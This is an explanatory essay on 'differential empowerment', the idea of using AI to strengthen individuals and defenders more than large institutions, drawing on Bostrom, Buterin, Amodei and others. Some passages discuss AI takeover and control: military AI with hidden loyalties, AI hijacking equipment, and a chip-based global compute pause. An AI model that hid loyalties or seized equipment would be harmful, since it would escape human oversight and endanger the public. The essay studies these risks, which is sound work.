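# Differential Empowerment: AI Analysis for Individuals and Small Groups, and the Risk of Misuse

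## What differential empowerment means and where the idea comes from

Differential empowerment is the strategy of using artificial intelligence (AI) to improve the ability of individuals and small groups to find information, understand it and defend themselves, and to improve these abilities more than AI improves them in large institutions. No standard text defines the phrase. It is a label for a family of proposals, most of them from the last few years, that share this goal but differ in many other ways.

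Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and her landlord, a property company, keeps the deposit. Without help she may well let it go, because she does not know which deductions the law allows and a lawyer would cost more than the deposit. With an AI assistant, she can upload photos of the lease and the company's list of deductions, learn which items look unlawful, and send a competent letter the same evening. But the company's staff can also use an AI assistant to analyze ten thousand leases, compare her letter with every earlier dispute, and identify the tenants who tend to give up after one refusal.

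AI now gives both sides some analytic uplift, meaning they are better able to find, interpret and use information. Her chance of getting the deposit back depends on relative uplift, which is her gain compared with the company's. (The same assistant would help a dishonest tenant forge a cleaning receipt. This is misuse uplift, the gain AI gives someone trying to do harm over what they could do without it.) A firm that sells both sides the same assistant at the same price may do a lot of good without changing the balance between them. A city that pays for a tenants' version that includes local housing judgments and the landlord's history of disputes is trying to shift that balance toward tenants.

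### Three aims

Advocates of such measures usually have three aims, which they often treat as one. The first is to favour defence over attack by shifting the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. The second is to favour small actors over large ones. The third is to favour understanding over the power to act, so that people get better at knowing what is going on before anyone gets much better at doing things to others.

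A technology can easily serve one of these aims without serving the others. An air-defence network under a national army serves defence but does not empower a village. A cheap armed drone gives a small group a power that only states used to have, but mainly for attack. A forecasting system inside a finance ministry improves understanding in an already large institution. The deposit dispute is hard to classify for a different reason, since each party regards the other as the attacker. Understanding is also hard to separate from action, because someone who knows exactly how a program fails has already done most of the work needed to break into it.

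### The order of inventions

The oldest of these ideas is to favour defence over attack. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards other technologies create. He was pessimistic about bans. He reasoned that if a technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, somebody will probably develop it despite any agreement, and that if the technology is a weapon that copies itself, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. Governments and funders still have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and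 sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible. He considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, with an exception for countries "we identify as responsible".

The exception is significant because Bostrom showed no special sympathy for small actors. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes regulation easier to enforce, and he argued in the same paper that a powerful state might have to use force against a country that refused to restrain dangerous nanotechnology. But in an early version of the preference for understanding, he also listed information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence, which he said can make people smarter "individually and collectively".

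### Buterin's d/acc

Two decades later, Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, brought small actors into the argument. His *d/acc* (2025) restated a programme he had first published in late 2023. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He wrote partly in response to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose followers want technology in general to advance faster. Buterin instead advises people to be selective, building technologies that make defence easier in ways that don't require anyone to hand more power to a central authority.

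Buterin thinks the two halves of this idea support each other. Where defence is easy, communities can govern themselves without a protector, and he points to Switzerland and to Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest. Feudal Europe is a counterexample, and Buterin himself says he does not have its lords and castles in mind. Castles were excellent defences, but they favoured lords because few others could afford them. Easy defence therefore helps small actors only if they can own the means of defence, and a programme that checks the offence-defence balance but not the price will miss this.

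He defends the combination by considering what happens when each part is removed. Without the concern for defence, it becomes decentralised acceleration, in which everyone gets access to everything. That may prevent dictatorship by the particular group one is worried about, but where attack is easy, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then never giving up that role. He adds that it also offers no solution if AIs come to hold power over humans as a whole.

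Without decentralisation, safety has to come from a strong central authority. His most extreme example is a scenario from the debate over the vulnerable world hypothesis (the idea that some future invention may let almost anyone devastate civilisation), in which everyone wears a tag that uploads sound and video for machines to inspect. He objects that the danger often starts with the central authority, and he cites Covid as evidence. Governments funded the kind of virus research that may have caused the pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The first example is weaker evidence than the second because scientists still dispute whether such research caused the pandemic.

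Without acceleration, the world loses the benefits of growth, and anyone who cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has held so far, but doubts that this kind of restraint can last forever.

What he would like instead he describes through an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists publish the sequence of a new virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Open-source instructions for a vaccine follow within weeks. An AI assistant that runs on a person's own device steers someone with an immune condition towards the safest restaurants, using air readings that thousands of participants share under cryptographic privacy protection. Filtered indoor air has already slowed the spread, and it is enough that about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. All three aims are present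 here: the tools protect, private people hold them, and most of what they deliver is information. (It is a story, of course, and Buterin chose the numbers.)

In the same essay, Buterin takes the word "empowerment" from the Pirate Parties, the European movements of the late 2000s that campaigned for digital rights. He uses it to mean both freedom from interference and having the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. His agenda has since found backers and opponents. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, used its interview with him to point listeners to a programme called def/acc at Entrepreneur First, which invests in very young companies. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from the venture-capital firm a16z, he and Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. A month later, *Vitalik Buterin on Human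 Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed his newer term "sanctuary technology", which describes systems that offer safety and coordination while leaving individual freedom intact.

### Making AI safe enough to spread

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made an economic version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title plays on the resource curse, the tendency of oil-rich governments to neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Drago and Laine argue that a state or company that earned its income from AI would likewise lose its reason to invest in people. They propose averting catastrophes, diffusing AI widely, and making institutions more democratic.

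Drago and Laine want to avert catastrophe for political reasons as well as the obvious ones. They expect that a large AI-enabled disaster, or a narrow escape from one, would lead governments to restrict AI development to very few organizations, and that the new powers would outlast the emergency. So anyone who wants AI widely spread has an interest in first reducing the catastrophic risks by technical means: screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, rewriting old and vulnerable software, and keeping AI systems within the goals their makers give them. AI would then be spread through tools that complement workers, models that a small business can adapt with its own data, and models aligned with the individual user. Drago and Laine hope this would give many people years in which to acquire skills, savings and a stake in the AI economy, though they do not claim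 it would keep people economically relevant for good. They also concede that the same tools may widen the gap between the most talented and everyone else.

Some of the measures for averting harm look a lot like central control. The scheme for tracking purchases of dangerous biological materials, which its proponents compare to banks' anti-money-laundering systems, needs someone to run it. This is defensible because a narrow check at one point in the supply chain leaves nearly everybody else alone. But it means that the choice between central and decentralised safety is a matter of degree, even for people who feel strongly about it.

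Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt arrive at an overlapping list from a different starting point in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the work of a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. They ask which AI applications would help humanity survive, and sort them into three groups:

- Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and judge what is true. Forecasting and fact-checking systems belong here.
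- Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements that all of them would prefer but cannot now negotiate or verify. One example is an AI arms inspector that both sides can trust to confirm compliance without leaking what it has seen.
- Risk-targeted applications address one hazard each, for instance by automating research into AI safety or by screening for pandemic pathogens.

Companies will build most of these eventually, but the argument for building them sooner, like Bostrom's, is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose AI makes some new kind of pathogen feasible in month 24 and a detector for it feasible in month 27. Bringing the detector forward by four months would close a three-month gap without protection. Where no such threat is approaching, gaining four months is much less valuable. Forethought lists several ways to gain time: collecting training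 data for the task, building tests that measure performance on it, persuading those who control computing power to allocate some, and removing obstacles to adoption such as poor interfaces. One developer can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application tends to require everyone's consent.

This plan does not require small actors to gain more than large ones. Many of its intended users are AI companies and governments, and it includes better information security to stop powerful models from spreading, which conflicts directly with what Drago and Laine want from diffusion. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. The phrase "small groups" is therefore ambiguous, because it also covers ten people with a large AI workforce, whom differential empowerment should favour least.

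### Too few hands, or too many

The fear behind the strategy is that those ten people would no longer need anybody else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains the reasoning. Big undertakings have so far required big workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable, and those who aren't persuaded can strike, resign or refuse orders. A leader with enough AI workers could carry out such projects without human workers' consent.

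Even if everyone has an AI assistant, the largest gains go to whoever has the best systems. Companies already use some models that they have not released. If one developer automated AI research before the others, it could use each system to build a better one, and its lead might grow until rivals could not catch up. 80,000 Hours describes several routes from that position to political control, which could reinforce one another. Someone might seize a government outright, using military AI systems that obey a person instead of the law or that have loyalties their makers have hidden in them. Wealth might also lead to control more slowly, because a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve voters whose work it no longer taxed. Or people might lose the ability to see what is happening, because the powerful conceal it, because events move too fast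 for anyone without the best AI, or because the AI advisers people rely on subtly favour the companies that built them.

Differential empowerment helps much more against some of these routes than others. Giving many people better analysis directly counters the loss of understanding, and 80,000 Hours lists tools for reasoning and coordination among its remedies. Analysis helps against economic dependence to the extent that it keeps people worth employing or lets them organise. It can help against a robot army only beforehand, if enough people notice in time who controls the machines.

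80,000 Hours acknowledges that the whole scenario is open to doubt. It calls the economic routes speculative and gives several reasons why power might stay spread out: competition may keep strong models available to everyone, the feedback loop in AI research may stall, and most of today's powerful people would lose from someone else's takeover. It also gives an argument against the strategy itself, which is that the risk of catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

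People who find that argument persuasive tend to have the opposite fear, that many actors could each do enormous harm. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk that AI safety is split between these two fears. One camp sees AI risk as anarchy, and its standard example is terrorists using a language model to get biological weapons. The natural remedy on this view is central control. The other camp sees the risk as concentration of power and wants decentralisation and openness. Ngo leans towards the second camp and considers both reasonable.

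He offered this as a rough sketch, and parts of it are too simple. He matched the camps to American politics, with Democrats for control and Republicans for openness, but the American left has also campaigned to break up large technology companies. Some people also don't fit neatly into either camp. 80,000 Hours has both fears, and it recommends sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe and with several trusted bodies where it is not. Still, the sketch captures a real difficulty. If an authority is strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, people seeking power will have reason to capture it, but if anyone can download a model, terrorists can too. Ngo looks to constitutional checks and balances for a solution. Buterin, like Drago and Laine, looks to defensive technology, which would make wide access less dangerous and so weaken the case for a strong authority.

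### Short timelines

The argument against his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which pointed out that defensive technology takes time to build. If strong AI is 50 years away, the critics said, we can concentrate on building good things. But they said AI may match human abilities in general in three years and far exceed them three years later. In that case, someone also has to slow down the bad things, which means regulation that powerful people will resent.

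The objection has become stronger since then. In 2025, Drago and Laine used measurements by the evaluation organisation METR to estimate that AI systems would take almost seven years to reach month-long software tasks at 80% reliability. METR's January 2026 update found that the length of task the best systems complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months in the longer series. The two figures use different reliability levels, but the faster doubling casts doubt on the seven-year estimate.

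Buterin answers by asking what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time as short as five years. He distrusts detailed rules because lawmakers fit them too closely to the technology of the day. California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon after, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments normally exempt their own militaries from regulation.

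His first choice is therefore liability, the duty to pay for damage you cause. He would place it as close to the user as possible, because the user decides what the AI does and developers would then have a reason to build tools that stay under a person's direction. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to firms that offer AI as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it in the course of causing a disaster. A hospital or a cloud provider would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, and lawmakers would not have to guess in advance which defences work. He admits that liability does not apply to militaries.

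If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one design, a chip in industrial AI hardware would stop the machine unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops.

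This concedes a lot to the critics. Since the machines would need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's industrial AI, including the systems that defenders use. A programme meant to keep power decentralised would therefore rely on a highly centralised control. The all-or-nothing rule prevents a signatory from favouring its friends, but not from halting everything in a panic. Manufacturers would also have to fit the chips well before a crisis, because hardware without them would keep running. Buterin describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps that buy time for defences, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

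## When a shared tool helps the weaker side, and when it helps attackers

A small calculation shows when an AI assistant would help the tenant get her deposit back. Let x stand for the useful analysis she can bring to the dispute and y for what her landlord can bring, and suppose that her chance of winning is

p = x/(x + y)

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function, because it converts what each side invests into a chance of success. Nobody has measured a "unit of analysis", so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose the tenant starts with 1 unit and the company with 100.

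| What the AI tool does | Tenant | Company | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Multiplies both sides' analysis by 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Adds 50 units to each side | 51 | 150 | 25% |
| Adds 50 units to the tenant and 500 to the company | 51 | 600 | 8% |
| Adds 50 units to the tenant and 5,000 to the company | 51 | 5,100 | 1% |

Multiplying both amounts by the same number doesn't change her chance, because only their ratio matters in this formula. A tool works roughly like that if it makes each hour of skilled work more productive, since the company has far more skilled hours. A tool that supplies knowledge she lacked, such as which deductions the law allows, is closer to addition. The company's lawyers already knew most of that. If they gained nothing from the tool, her chance would be 51/151, or about 34%.

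The tenant started with a hundredth of the company's analysis, so her chance of winning rises above 1% unless the company adds at least a hundred times as much analysis as she does. That condition is easy to meet, so a cheap assistant can help weak parties a little even when strong ones buy a much better one. But with an 8% chance, she still loses more than nine disputes in ten. For a large shift in power, the tool has to supply what the weak side lacks, and spending more must not buy much more of it.

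The weaker side often lacks complementary assets, which are the things besides the AI that a user needs to benefit from it, such as money, data or legal standing. If the tenant took no photographs when she moved in, she may be able to use only 5 of her 50 extra units, and her chance against a company with 150 is then 6/156, about 4%. The formula can also overstate the weaker side's chances, because in some contests a moderate lead nearly always decides the result. Economists represent this by raising both x and y to a power. Squaring them cuts her 25% chance to about 10%, and her 8% chance to less than 1%.

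### Counting successful attacks

The tenant's chance depends on what her opponent does with the tool. An attacker's chance often depends on something that the tool does not improve, like the lock on a stranger's door or the human immune system. So a tool that makes everybody ten times as capable can leave the tenant exactly where she was and still make such attacks more common. The expected number of successful attacks is

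users × share of users with harmful aims × chance that such a user succeeds

If 1 in 100,000 of a tool's 1,000,000 users is malicious, there are ten potential attackers. (These numbers are illustrative too.) If each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is about 10%. If AI raises each attacker's chance to 3%, those figures rise to 0.3 and about 26%. Defenders would then have to cut the attackers' new success rate by two-thirds to return to the old level of risk. This calculation leaves out the benefits to the other 999,990 users, which anyone deciding whether to release the tool would also have to weigh.

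Attacks also differ enormously in severity. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 successful attacks kill ten people each and the remaining one kills ten million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per success, nearly all of them from the worst case. Defenders who stopped every ordinary attack but missed that one would prevent only about 0.1% of the expected deaths. People also know least about the probability of the worst case, so a small change in that guess can outweigh everything else in the estimate.

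Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between seizing power and causing destruction in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else combined, so he worries about the actors who are already strongest. Weak actors can also cause destruction when it is much easier than defence, and he worries about them because there are so many.

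### When both sides invest more

In the deposit formula, doubling both sides' analysis has no effect. Some scholars of war define the offence-defence balance in a way that makes the same assumption. A 3:1 balance means that an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, which implies that $6 million would defeat $2 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why this can be wrong. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because invaders go around the wall. With twice the money it can close the gap, and its protection much more than doubles. They suggest that the fall of France in 1940 is a real example. The Maginot Line, the French chain of fortifications, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France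 might have defended itself better.

They find the same pattern in software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, both sides search for them at random, and each unit of effort turns up one. If the attacker puts in A units and the defenders D, neither more than N, the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D)/N

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds times the share that the defenders have missed. In a program with 100 flaws, 10 units of effort on each side give the attacker 9 zero days, and 50 units on each side give 25. With 80 units each, the number falls back to 16, and with 100 it reaches zero because the defenders have found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. More investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

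A defender gets this result only if it can make any single point safe and, with enough money, every point safe at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack can do so, since interceptors packed tightly enough to stop everything would get in each other's way. For example, if each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, an average of 2 out of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 out of 100 get past 100. In that case, growth on both sides favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) for future work, although both are central to misuse by small groups. Complete coverage looks unlikely for either, since nobody can make every person immune to every virus or able to spot every plausible lie.

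Even for software, there are serious reasons to doubt that the later, defensive phase will arrive. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that the flaws defenders find are rarely ones attackers would also have found, so looking for flaws gives little protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this fits their model when both sides search only a little. They expect more overlap as the searches become thorough, and perhaps sooner if both sides use automated tools that tend to find the same flaws. But they also assume in their model that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If AI writes insecure code faster than AI can check it, the defenders may never catch up.

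The formula is also less reassuring for small defenders. If the attacker can manage 50 units of effort and the defender only 10, it gives 45 zero days. A tool that doubles both amounts raises this to 80. One that multiplies them by five still leaves 50, and only a tenfold increase brings the number to zero. Equal multiplication made no difference to the tenant, but here it makes the weak defender much worse off before it helps. A volunteer who maintains a free piece of software could be in this position, unless a richer organisation searches the code and shares what it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender, which overstates the defender's strength when those people don't cooperate.

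Increasing attackers' advantage can sometimes leave both sides better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and cheaper. This offers little reassurance about lone attackers, who may have nothing anyone could threaten in return.

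### Who can use new knowledge

These models assume both sides already have the tool, but often someone first has to decide whether to publish it. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics answered with an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such models to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

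Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider the analogy with software misleading. Software makers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Other kinds of knowledge help defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing designs for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

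They think that AI misuse tends to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits useful social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Recognising people by their voices normally works well, and the habit can't be patched like software. Automatic detection could help, but it might require monitoring phone calls, and it would flag some genuine ones. Attackers can also use the detector themselves. Researchers built a model called Grover to generate fake news so that the threat could be studied. They found that if they first discarded the articles Grover's detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of these articles.

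Whether publication helps attackers also depends on what they could have learned without it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may be able to discover the result itself, while an unskilled teenager may be unable to use it even after publication. Publishing working code extends the zone to less skilled people, and publishing a trained model extends it to people who could not afford the training. An AI assistant that can explain a paper and get its code to run probably extends it to people who could have done nothing with the same publication in 2020.

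Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they deliberately leave out its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress. But withholding research can also hurt small actors, because many small defenders are in the Goldilocks zone too. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook could probably discover a useful defence by itself. A local newspaper trying to check a suspicious recording could not, so withholding the tool hurts the weakest defenders most and can widen the gap between defenders even when it reduces attacks. This objection to withholding is strong when the newspaper can check the recording with the tool, but much weaker when the remedy would require millions of people to stop trusting voices on the telephone. One compromise Shevlane and Dafoe suggest is to put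 extra work into defensive tools and publish those while holding back the rest.

### When ability and motive meet

The misuse sum depends on the success rate of malicious users, which may be very different from that of users in general. Amodei argues that the people able to cause mass death are mostly not the people who want to. Someone who could create and release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to murder strangers rarely has the discipline to acquire those skills. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. But neither used a contagious disease. Amodei fears that AI could guide an ordinary malicious person through the whole process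 over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the ten malicious users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out such an attack alone, and that AI raises this chance to 1%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold increase. A well-meaning expert's ability may barely change, so a test that measured the average gain across all users could miss almost the entire effect.

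An AI tool helps a tenant most when it supplies expertise the tenant lacks. This is a problem for differential empowerment, because such a tool may also be the one that most helps an unskilled attacker. But tenants and attackers need different knowledge, so an AI company can block help with pathogens and still answer questions about housing law. Anthropic uses filters to do this, and Amodei writes that in some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving the filters out.

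It is hard to check how strongly ability and motive are separated now. Many known terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim. He replies that if attacks require a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the same motive are not. That is a fair answer, but it means the record of successful attackers offers little support for his view. His better evidence is that crimes requiring little skill, like school shootings, attract people with the motive but not much ability. He also reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. How much that increase matters depends on how likely success was without AI.

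Amodei thinks the best objection to his own concern is that people may not use a weapon just because they can. A biological attack would take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and would be hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He would bet that an attack won't follow immediately once the means become widely available. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because the September 11 hijackers were patient and a motive this extreme has to lead to action only once. In the misuse sum, the objection may justify much lower estimates of the number of attackers and their success rate, but it doesn't change the severity of a successful attack.

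The motive may also spread to people who already have the ability. Harman (2026), in *The Dispossessed Capable*, worries about people who spend decades learning a profession and then lose their work to AI. He doesn't estimate how many would turn to violence, and presumably very few would. Still, this possibility is a reason not to treat the share of malicious users as fixed while AI changes users' lives.

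### When one attacker may be enough

In the misuse sum, halving the number of malicious people halves the expected number of attacks. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why this reduction might do much less to protect civilisation. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Nuclear weapons happen to be difficult to build, but the next discovery may lead to weapons that are easier to make.

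His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

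The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Halving the number of willing attackers can do little to prevent the devastation of civilisation. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom considers it roughly as likely that one person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number who are willing prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one,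 a range of less than a third of one power of ten. Bostrom estimates that it would reduce this kind of risk by about 5 or 10%. The misuse sum still gives the correct expected number of attacks, but it is a poor guide to whether civilisation survives them.

Bostrom thinks that speeding up protective technology can gain time but cannot solve the problem if destruction has a permanent advantage. He argues that a general solution would need policing that can stop almost anyone preparing such an attack. Buterin objects to the surveillance tags described in this paper, in which Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says his paper leaves out nearly all the drawbacks of such surveillance.

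The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worried that planning around very unlikely extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. His first point is a good answer to people who claim that the danger is already growing, but a weaker answer to Bostrom, because a single discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend.

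Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would interfere much less with ordinary people. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being allowed to buy a machine for making it. Attackers need complementary assets just as the tenant does, and restricting rare equipment can stop them without limiting what everyone else may learn. But this works only while the equipment is rare, so it wouldn't prevent an attack with a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

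## Individuals and large firms using the same AI assistants

The tenant and her landlord can already buy the same AI assistants, often at the same price. In *Power to the people* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued that people like her gain more from these assistants than organisations do. New technologies such as computers, GPS and the internet usually start with governments or armies, spread to companies, and reach ordinary people last. Karpathy thought large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had reversed this order. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when he wrote, and he believed it had changed their lives much more than it had changed Google or the US government.

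His first reason is that individuals lack breadth. He described the chatbots of early 2025 as almost expert in a very wide range of subjects, but shallow and prone to mistakes. A company already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so such a tool makes it slightly better at what it could already do. A person is usually expert in one subject at most, and with a chatbot she can read a contract, analyze data or write a small program without hiring anyone.

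Karpathy also points to what slows organisations down. Their work has to be compatible with old software and follow security rules, privacy law and the company's style guide, and an employee who passes on a single disastrous chatbot fabrication may lose their job. Large organisations also have bureaucracy, internal rivalries and thousands of people to retrain.

Karpathy expected this to last only while spending more did not get anyone a much better chatbot. That was the case in early 2025, when Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Once money could buy better AI, Karpathy expected large organisations to buy more intelligence and rich families to buy better tutors for their children. He thought that bigger models, longer computation on each question and many copies working together would widen the gap between cheap and expensive AI. Distillation, which trains a small model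 to imitate a large one, would narrow it.

Any advantage individuals have because organisations are slow ends when the organisations catch up, but the advantage they have because they lack specialists could last much longer, provided that Karpathy's condition holds.

### How far companies have got

Company surveys support the claim that organisations have been slow to benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. Although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real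 but conditional* cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of 4,454 chief executives said they had got nothing out of their AI investments.

McKinsey's survey does not establish that individuals are gaining from AI while firms are not. Most of the individuals in the survey run firms. Of the 1,490 respondents who answered the question about their own use of AI at work, 654 were top executives and another 424 were senior managers or other executives. A company can also benefit from AI without earning more, for instance if competition forces it to pass its savings on to customers. And the flat 37% does not measure whether the effects grew at the companies that already had them.

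Large companies have so far adopted AI agents faster than small ones. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, instead of only answering questions. McKinsey found that among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share that had moved agents beyond trials into wide use rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22%. This suggests that inertia is not the main obstacle to adoption, because inertia should hold back the largest organisations most.

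Companies also use AI to get the breadth of expertise that Karpathy thought they already had. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, reports that they used AI to combine what several kinds of expert might say so that one employee could take on a project. This makes sense, because employees at a company with a legal department may still be unable to reach a lawyer the same day.

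### One engineer with 64 agents

The case of Bun shows how much work one person can now direct. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version alone in a year, in a programming language called Zig. Zig leaves it to programmers to release memory correctly, and Bun had a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, but switching to it meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and says the team would never have done it.

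In May 2026 Sumner translated Bun's code in 11 days using Anthropic's AI model Claude. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. At the peak about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, largely in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults, and one made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the changes were wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. The finished translation produced about 16,000 errors when the copies tried to compile it, and they spent most of the remaining time fixing those errors and getting Bun's existing tests to pass.

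Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has. On 19 July, Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, noted that Bun had not yet put the new version into a regular release, although Anthropic's own coding tool was already running on it.

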